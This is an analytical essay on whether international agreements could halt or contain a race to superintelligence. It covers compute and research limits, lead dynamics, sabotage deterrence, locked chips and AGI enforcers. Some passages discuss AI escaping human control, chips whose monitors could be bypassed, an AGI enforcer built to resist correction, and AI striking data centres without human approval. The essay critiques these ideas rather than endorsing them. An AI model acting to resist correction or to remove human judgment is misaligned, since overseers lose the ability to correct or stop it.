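*The Closing Window*, which came out in August 2026, sets out 15 developments that could take governments past the point of no return. They fall into four groups: failures to control hardware, erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett also rates how hard each would be to reverse:

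| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
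| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

The five developments in the top row are all knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot reliably destroy. Chips are easier to recover, since governments can in principle find and move them. The developments also make one another worse. For example, a hundred thousand missing chips matter more after three years of algorithmic progress.

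These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, without probabilities or dates. They describe how hard each of the five would be to undo, not how likely it is to happen. Algorithmic progress is the only one that is clearly under way and has no obvious stopping point. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. The recommended steps would keep a halt possible without starting one, and include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor chip use.

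### Stopping both large training runs and research

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, designed their agreement around this problem. It limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, both far below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

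Low computing limits alone would not work for long. If methods improved 3-fold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single H100 within two and a half years to give the same protection. Soon afterwards, governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A breakthrough could also eliminate the safety margin without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues put its gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the larger training runs of 2017.

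The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue, and people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A technical body could tighten the limits immediately if it saw a security risk, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the agreement's governing council objected.

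The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

### Letting compute grow while holding back methods

Plan A would hold back new methods but let monitored companies keep adding chips. If their compute grew 4-fold a year while a hidden project stayed the same size, a 1,000-fold lead would become 16,000-fold in two years. Any dangerous system the hidden project eventually built would face much stronger ones, which might help contain it.

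However, adding compute to monitored data centres does not increase the amount needed to train a dangerous model. The hidden project reaches that amount as soon as before, or sooner if it learns from the monitored companies. Those companies may also build dangerous models themselves, and a thief who copied the weights would not need to train a model. Plan A therefore depends on keeping models secure and staying ahead, while MIRI's agreement depends on nobody building such a model.

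Both plans depend on slow algorithmic progress. Under MIRI's agreement, faster progress would let a hidden project build the first dangerous model. Under Plan A, it would give monitored companies less time to turn their larger stock of chips into a secure lead.

### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues agree that government restrictions on research are normally a bad idea, but they argue that this one is unavoidable because capability comes from both compute and methods, and a limit on only one would let progress continue through the other. They also point out that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

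MIRI wants the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but its draft is broad. Members would have to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Barnett's study of 36 innovations suggests why narrower rules might fail. A useful method can come from an experiment too small for any limit on chips to catch, so the rules would have to cover ideas and conversations as well.

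An authoritarian government could also use powers to track researchers and watch data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, since anyone else will see the harm from surveillance as certain and the concentration of power as speculative.

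Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Their task would be easier because few people can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. If well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to a remote institute, other governments might notice. But the Soviet Union hid its huge germ-weapons programme for a long time, which is a warning against relying on this. Interviews would also help little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

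States outside the agreement could continue the research openly. They might attract scientists from member countries, host secret projects for member governments and publish methods that make everyone's hidden chips more useful. Companies inside the agreement would complain of unfair competition, which might discourage other countries from joining.

MIRI replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all the supply of advanced chips. It could let members use its computing clusters and deny outsiders chips, chipmaking machines and access to its markets. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to help neutralise its large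 clusters over 12 months.

Denying chips to outsiders is the strongest part of this answer, since few countries could replace them. The threat of sanctions is weaker, because North Korea, MIRI's example of how the world can treat a state that pursues a forbidden technology, built nuclear weapons anyway. MIRI also concedes that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it expects this to take a state with few chips many years. That is plausible if the state has to make its own discoveries. But at the 10-fold rate, which reflects the whole AI industry's work, even a 1,000-fold advantage would last only three years.

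## Could one program get so far ahead that no one else can race?

Limits on chips and research need governments to work together. A single developer might shut out its rivals without any agreement, by getting so far ahead that they could never catch up. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has four steps:

1. A developer builds an AI that can do AI research.
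2. This AI designs a better successor, which does the next round of research faster still. A developer that gets here slightly before its rivals pulls away from them.
3. While the rivals are far behind, the leader's AI becomes able to invent weapons, break into computer systems and outplan any government. The leader then has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader uses this advantage to stop anyone else from building a comparable AI.

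Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how long step 2 takes compared with the usual gap between rival projects. If it takes days or weeks, a rival a few months behind has no time to respond. If it takes decades, rivals can copy the leader's methods and catch up. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

### When does a six-month lead grow?

In a simple model, the leader's lead is the number of months of work without AI that separate it from the follower. Better AI speeds up the leader's research, so each month of lead adds *a* to its speed advantage over the follower. The follower closes a share *c* of the gap each month by copying. After t months, a lead that began at six months is 6 × e^((a − c)t) months, so it grows if *a* is greater than *c* and shrinks if *a* is less than *c*.

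| Speed gained per month of lead (a) | Share of the gap copied per month (c) | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 10% | 10% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 10% | 20 months | 66 months |
| 20% | 30% | 1.8 months | 0.5 months |

The lead grows only if *a* is larger than *c*. Even if AI speeds up the leader's research, rivals can still close the gap by copying quickly.

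A leader with more chips also moves faster, whatever the size of its lead. If the extra chips add *k* to its speed, the lead settles at *k* ÷ (*c* − *a*) months, as long as *c* is larger than *a*. If chips add 35% and *c* is five percentage points above *a*, the lead settles at seven months, the average American lead over China since 2023. If *a* rises above *c*, the lead never settles.

A lead can become more dangerous even if its length stays the same. If AI made everyone's research ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would be behind by as much work as ordinarily takes five years.

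### How large are the leads in 2026?

On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines several dozen tests, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rate gives a rough way to turn differences in score into time. The table does this for some of the best models in Epoch AI's data from May 2026:

| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
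| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the true order of the American companies may be different. The lead also passed from OpenAI to Google in March 2025 and back in April. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware. Alberto nevertheless expects other companies to struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the two companies' revenues and test scores in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

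Estimates of how far China trails the United States conflict, partly because some are in percentages and others in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's annual AI Index. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on a test called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A small gap in scores can still reflect a long delay, because a test no longer separates the leading models once most of them do well on it.

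China looks worse when the gap is estimated in months. CAISI, an American government evaluator, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also reports that Artificial Analysis found the gap roughly constant. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the company's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although a recent change of tests had slightly hurt Chinese models.

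Anyone with enough chips can run models with published weights, which limits how far behind the leader they have to be. Epoch AI found that these models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

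Most of these measurements show followers keeping pace. But they cover only released models, and a company that used its best model internally for six months before releasing it could be much further ahead than its public scores suggest.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an internal experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

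When AI writes 80% of the code, research becomes less than five times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55% as long as before, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

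That statement puts a rough ceiling on *a*. Against a rival six months behind with no help from AI, Anthropic would gain less than 100% of the ordinary pace, or less than about 17% for each month of lead. Real rivals have AI almost as good as Anthropic's, so *a* is probably much lower. The stable American lead over China also suggests that *c* is still larger than *a*. Otherwise the United States, which has far more chips, would have kept pulling away.

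This could change quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a drastic acceleration since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he sees AI's growing role in building its successors as the start of self-improvement. Anthropic has sketched two possible futures. In the first, which Anthropic believes it is heading toward, AI greatly multiplies what people can do while they still set the direction. In the second, AI improves itself without them, and *a* could jump well above 17%.

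### Does any developer control most of the chips?

No developer is close to getting that far ahead. By the estimates given earlier, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had access to about 8% of them, Google DeepMind 7% and Anthropic 5%, or about a fifth in total.

A government could change this by pooling the country's chips. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that an American national project would have four to five times as much computing power as the largest existing project. Pooling alone would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

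### How followers catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that AI has diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it. Followers can also obtain the leader's work in several ways.

The most direct way to erase a lead is theft. A spy who copied a model's weights could immediately erase a lead of any length, if the spy's country had the chips and skills to use them. A widely used framework has five levels of security, and only the highest would protect a model from a top-priority operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they could not reach level four or five within a few months.

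Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, although this helps China less than people often assume. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian. But some important researchers have returned to China from the United States, including the head of Moonshot AI and Tencent's chief AI scientist.

Anyone can read published methods, and followers can train on a leading model's answers. Anthropic strengthened its defences against this kind of copying in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. A leader could go further and release nothing, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips and would still be exposed to theft and to staff leaving.

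### Why being ahead does not stop anyone else

Even if one developer's lead keeps growing, its rivals still have data centres and can go on training models until the leader stops them. To do that, the leader would have to cut off their chips, sabotage their work or use force. A company could not lawfully do any of these on its own, so it would need a government's help or an AI powerful enough to defy governments.

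The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a state with a much larger economy and much better conventional forces could not be confident of success.

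Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt more generally that a lead in AI would bring dominance. If AI capability is pictured as a ladder, an AI on rung 30 may well dominate a country whose AI is on rung 15, but not necessarily one whose AI is on rung 29. If each rung adds only a little, the leader needs a large gap, and all the ways of catching up make a large gap hard to keep. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and factories take longer to build than software. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, minerals, manufacturing and alliances matter too.

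Self-improving AI might put the leader far ahead before anyone could respond. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human government would have won.

They express these doubts in a small payoff table. Racing alone starts at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, and they then lower racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring domination. This only ties the two options, so a government that saw even a slightly greater benefit in winning would still prefer to race alone. Their case therefore depends heavily on how large one thinks the dangers are.

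### Would rivals wait to lose?

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could lead to war between great powers, and they expect the danger to come before anyone has won. If China expected an American project to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have to act before the project finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories and hope the war stayed limited.

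They think the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, but that requires a race so close that there is no time to spare for safety.

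Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the leader's work, China keeps up, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

Attacking a nuclear power would still be an enormous gamble, and a government might accept a serious risk of losing the race rather than take it. But even if Fearon's reassuring view of nuclear deterrence is right, the danger remains because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe. If they wrongly think a rival is about to make their weapons useless, they may attack anyway.

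### The case for a decisive lead

Supporters of a large American lead reply that the alternative is worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves show how a government could reach this conclusion. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If the officials consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build one. Donald Trump expressed the belief behind this reasoning in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

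Amodei wants a large lead partly because it would let American companies slow down for safety without falling behind. To protect the lead, Amodei favours keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, preventing the theft of models and limiting unauthorised copying of models through their outputs. This argument does not depend on a lead making world domination possible, because a lead of a few months is enough to slow down for a few months.

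But a leader that slows down uses up its lead. The lead also gives China a reason to try harder. China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

Advocates of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a race leaves researchers less time to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

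Mueller suggests three ways to deter an attack on a leading project: making its data centres harder to damage, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals by sharing information or technology. The third conflicts with the aim of a decisive lead, because sharing technology to reassure China would also help it catch up.

Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make war less likely, because the period before AGI, when each side is guessing what the other has, is the most dangerous. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is also weaker when the leader hides its progress than when the race is open.

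### Joining the leader instead of racing it

The leader might not have to stop its rivals if they chose to join it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger suggested in the charter is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

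The promise is hard to apply when a race is close. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would meet the numerical condition, but OpenAI could reasonably expect to get there first. OpenAI would also judge whether Anthropic was careful enough, and no outside body could make it keep the promise. Even if the two companies had pooled their chips at the end of 2025, they would have had only about 13% of the world's computing power.

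Other proposals would merge governments' efforts. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. Unlike OpenAI's promise, MAGIC would combine a merger with technical exclusion.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares building one joint system with building separate systems designed to avoid conflict. A joint system would end the race among the developers who join and make it harder for them to back out. But they would have to combine rival teams, agree on what the system should do and divide the benefits. The article's author knows of no organisations that merged to solve a coordination problem of this kind.

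Countries have usually shared large scientific projects because each lacked something it needed. European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN because none could afford the machines alone. NASA brought Russia into the International Space Station for its unique experience with space stations. The United States and China can each pay for their own AI programmes, so they have less reason to merge them unless they fear the race itself.

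Britain's atomic project shows how a merger can end. Britain could not build a bomb alone during the war, so in 1943 it joined the American effort under the Quebec Agreement. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most of the sharing. Britain then used what its scientists had learned to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### What would hold a merger together?

A joint AI project would need to make leaving less useful than it was for Britain. The members could encrypt the model's weights and split the key so no government could run the model alone. But their researchers would still go home knowing how to build it. So the members would also have to limit the chips each kept outside the project, and check compliance with the same inspections and searches for hidden sites that any other agreement needs.

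Developers would probably find it easier to agree early on how to divide the benefits. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers have less to fight over when they cannot yet tell which arrangement would favour them. Once one developer is clearly ahead, it will want a larger share or may see no reason to merge at all.

The project would also need a limit on its own speed, because pooling chips and researchers could end the race but still bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

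### Who would control the winner?

Any project that could stop the rest of the world from racing would also be powerful at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. A coup normally needs many people to obey orders, and some may refuse. An AI that always obeyed its operators would remove that protection. Katzke and Futerman therefore want such a system to follow constitutional principles that its operators cannot override, but they doubt that a fast and secret project would leave time to work out those principles.

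Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called the concentration of power in one person or company a major risk of AI, alongside losing control of the technology. A joint international project could reduce this risk by requiring several governments to approve every important decision. But if one government took control of the project, or if they all agreed to misuse it, nobody outside would have the chips to build a rival.

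## Could an agreement be made impossible to leave?

A joint project, like any other agreement, lasts only as long as its members want it to. Inspections could not save the Iran nuclear deal, because the United States left it openly.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees the same problem in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change.

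A new president's lower estimate of the danger can be enough to end an agreement. In the stag hunt table used earlier, an American president who races against a cautious rival gains 2 in expected winnings and loses 4 in added danger, so the president holds back. If the next president estimates the added danger at 1, racing becomes the better choice. No chips would have moved, and inspectors would report full compliance until the day of the withdrawal.

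The legal form of a deal may make it easier to leave. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deal between Trump and Xi instead, after an AI disaster. A later president could drop such a deal without asking the Senate, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

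Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance that its own agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year and reach 73% over two decades. To keep governments in longer, the agreement's supporters would have to threaten those that leave, build the rules into the chips, or hand enforcement to AI.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

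In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a deterrent that does not need a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then turn to cyberattacks against data centres or power plants, and use missiles as a last resort. The three men think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

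Under MAIM, a government can quit an agreement, but it must expect to lose the project it quit for. To stop the project, rivals have to notice it in time, decide to sabotage it and succeed. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 80% and 90%, sabotage stops the project about 65% of the time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 6 and a mutual race is worth 5. If successful sabotage leads back to a mutual race, a 65% chance of it deters a government from quitting only when winning is worth less than about 8.

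Critics doubt that rivals would notice in time. From outside, a data centre where AI is automating research looks like one that serves customers, and satellites can't detect a better algorithm. A state might strike too late or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply the missing information, which is plausible while AI companies' security is as poor as it is now. But if a developer improved its security, rivals would find it harder to judge whether they needed to strike, and when.

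It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but one critic of Plan A, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, imagines nuclear deterrence if the only warning were the verdict of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. MAIM has the same weakness, because it would also depend on disputed expert judgment. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke them, and they single out projects in which AI improves AI with little human involvement. That is a useful place to draw a line, but companies are approaching it gradually. AI already writes most of the code at some of them, and there will be no clear moment when it goes from being heavily used in the research to taking it over.

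Sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would limit this danger by starting with the mildest sabotage and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would make a strike less harmful, but the country under attack may still retaliate more severely. MAIM also requires data centres to stay vulnerable, whereas Karl Mueller suggests protecting them to discourage attack. A government that moved its data centres underground could escape the threat altogether. Its rivals would see the construction and have to decide whether to bomb the site before it was finished.

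### Chips that will not run forbidden work

Enforcing rules built into chips would not depend on anyone's willingness to attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe how this might work between states. Their report is the last of three on the idea that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second, "guarantee" processor, which could report on the chip's work, like the monitors discussed earlier, or block work that broke agreed rules. For example, it might stop a training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

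Digital signatures would control the rules:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores a public key in each processor for every approver. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and each keeps a matching private key secret.
2. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them with their private keys.
3. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip's owner must install a newer set.
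4. If the owner does not, the chip locks.

If the American government decided to leave, it could repeal every law connected with the agreement, but the chips in Texas would still block the forbidden work. It would have to defeat the processors or manufacture chips without them. No country can currently make frontier chips by itself, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. Leaving would still be possible, but slow enough for others to react.

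The same processors could help with missing chips. If each chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, governments could refuse to renew the licences of chips that had disappeared. A hidden cluster would then stop working unless its owner had bypassed the processors.

Rules of this kind can cover only what a chip can measure. A chip can count operations, but whether a calculation is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the result. The rules would also do nothing about the millions of chips already in use. Since neither bloc would trust the other's processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest using one from each, with the chip locking if their outputs differ. The second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%.

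### Who would hold the keys?

If every approver has to sign, any one of them can block a change. Suppose each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a particular correction. The chance that all of them agree is 81% with two approvers, but only about 35% with ten. Because the rules expire, a deadlock could also shut down AI chips worldwide.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. If one approver is enough, a state could sign a stricter set of rules in public and secretly extend the old set for its own chips. If it takes two out of three, those two could threaten to let the third one's chips lock. Numbering every signature in sequence might prevent secret extensions, but researchers have not worked out the details.

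A security flaw would be worse, because a state that learned how to disable the processors would be the only one free of the rules and could withhold its signature to keep every other state bound. Mainly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements in which chips only report to be more stable than those in which chips enforce the rules. A state that discovers cheating can resume its own work at once if its chips only report, but must first unlock them if they enforce. Making an agreement harder to leave may therefore increase the reward for successful cheating.

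Their model of whether a state would stay gives mutual restraint a value of 1, and gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Leaving pays if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning the race, comes to more than 1. The lowest chance of winning at which leaving pays is then:

| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk of catastrophe |
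|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% |

Aarne and Petrie argue for the first row, assuming that powerful states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. In that row, the agreement holds comfortably if others detect a violation quickly, because the state that leaves then has little more than an even chance of winning. In the third row, it fails even with instant detection, because an even chance is enough to make leaving worthwhile. The model overstates the agreement's stability by treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3, the first figure in the table would fall from 74% to 68%.

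Aarne and Petrie say enforcement by the chips would be more stable in one situation, where a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours. Retaliation would then come too late, and only a lock would help. They did not find this situation particularly plausible in 2025, but Plan A could make it plausible because it lets governments accumulate so many chips.

### Destroying the chips built after the deal

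Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quantifies the danger that both sides would race with many more chips if the deal collapsed. Under the plan, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

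The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that a breakdown would return both to roughly their old relative positions.

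*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends the odd choice of locations for the data centres. A country might manage to defend data centres on its own soil, or its rival might decide that attacking them was too much trouble. American forces could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, so the United States would do best to destroy its own equipment as it left, and nobody would need to bomb the site.

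### Would anyone carry out the destruction?

Forethought doubts that an agreement could be made impossible to leave. Plan A needs a government that will strike first even though it knows it will lose its own data centres in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to strike first. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy both countries' new chips or keep its own and race.

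The first choice would be ruinous by the late 2030s. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. China would still end up behind. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. The United States might also have copied its newest model out of the data centres before they were destroyed. A Chinese leader would have to believe very firmly that the American project might kill everyone, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

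Friedman sees the opposite danger, that somebody might act too soon. Nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack and retaliate later, so a government that receives a doubtful warning can wait. But data centres on a rival's border cannot survive such an attack, so each side has a reason to seize or destroy something during a false alarm. The critic in the exchange with the AI Futures Project adds that a country could trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' chips would leave China relatively stronger.

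The same critic points out that the plan offers almost no options between talking and destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents settle the matter by shouting and threatening each other over the phone. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a procedure for resolving disputes, so the result depends on more than who is stronger.

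The AI Futures Project replies that it would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The plan's co-author adds that each side would lose little, since both would return to where they started. This is reasonable for the first year or two, but much less so once whole economies run on the new chips.

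Forethought prefers to avoid accumulating the chips. Governments could hold the number of chips steady at first and let methods improve slowly. If this turned out to be the more dangerous course, they could add chips later, whereas few governments would agree to scrap chips they had already built. The drawback is that better methods, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. To prevent hesitation, Forethought also suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a state that breaks the deal, without waiting for human approval.

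### AGI as the enforcer

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a far more ambitious argument of this kind, concluding that AGI could allow an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Institutions normally drift because their founders die, successors reinterpret the rules and officials disobey, and AGI could remove each of these causes.

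The founders could store their aims as a working AGI that understood them in detail, instead of as a text that later readers might twist. Digital files can be copied exactly, so many copies with error correction could preserve that AGI unchanged. When a new question arose, the institution could run the original and ask it. If the AGIs doing the daily work began to drift, the institution could replace them with fresh copies. AGIs would also serve as officials, inspectors and soldiers, so the institution would not depend on people who might refuse orders or stage a coup. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that most of the world's economic and military power would have to support the institution at the start, so that no outsider could overthrow it.

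To apply this to AI development, the United States and China would write down what nobody may build and assign AGIs to prevent it. Neither country could alter these AGIs, so a later president who wanted to race could not stop them.

The enforcer is itself an AGI, so somebody has to build one before it can restrain the race to build one. It must also be more trustworthy than anyone can yet make it. An enforcer with slightly wrong aims would pursue them just as persistently, and it would be designed to resist correction. AGI therefore cannot get an agreement started. At best, it could take over enforcement after inspections, threats or locked chips had kept the agreement in place long enough for researchers to solve alignment. Forethought mentions such a handover, in which aligned AI might enforce a ban indefinitely.

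A simpler system that only monitored for violations and destroyed data centres might be ready earlier, but it would remove human judgment, a safeguard that has mattered before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

### Could a permanent deal be acceptable to both sides?

More broadly, Friedman argues that Plan A treats a political problem as a technical one. To attract China, the plan offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring does not create terms that both would accept. Making the deal permanent probably makes bargaining harder, since neither side could correct a bad deal later.

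Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each country would gain the other's strengths. The American government would suddenly be able to direct private companies as China's does, and the Chinese government would open itself to independent auditors. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likewise says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leadership.

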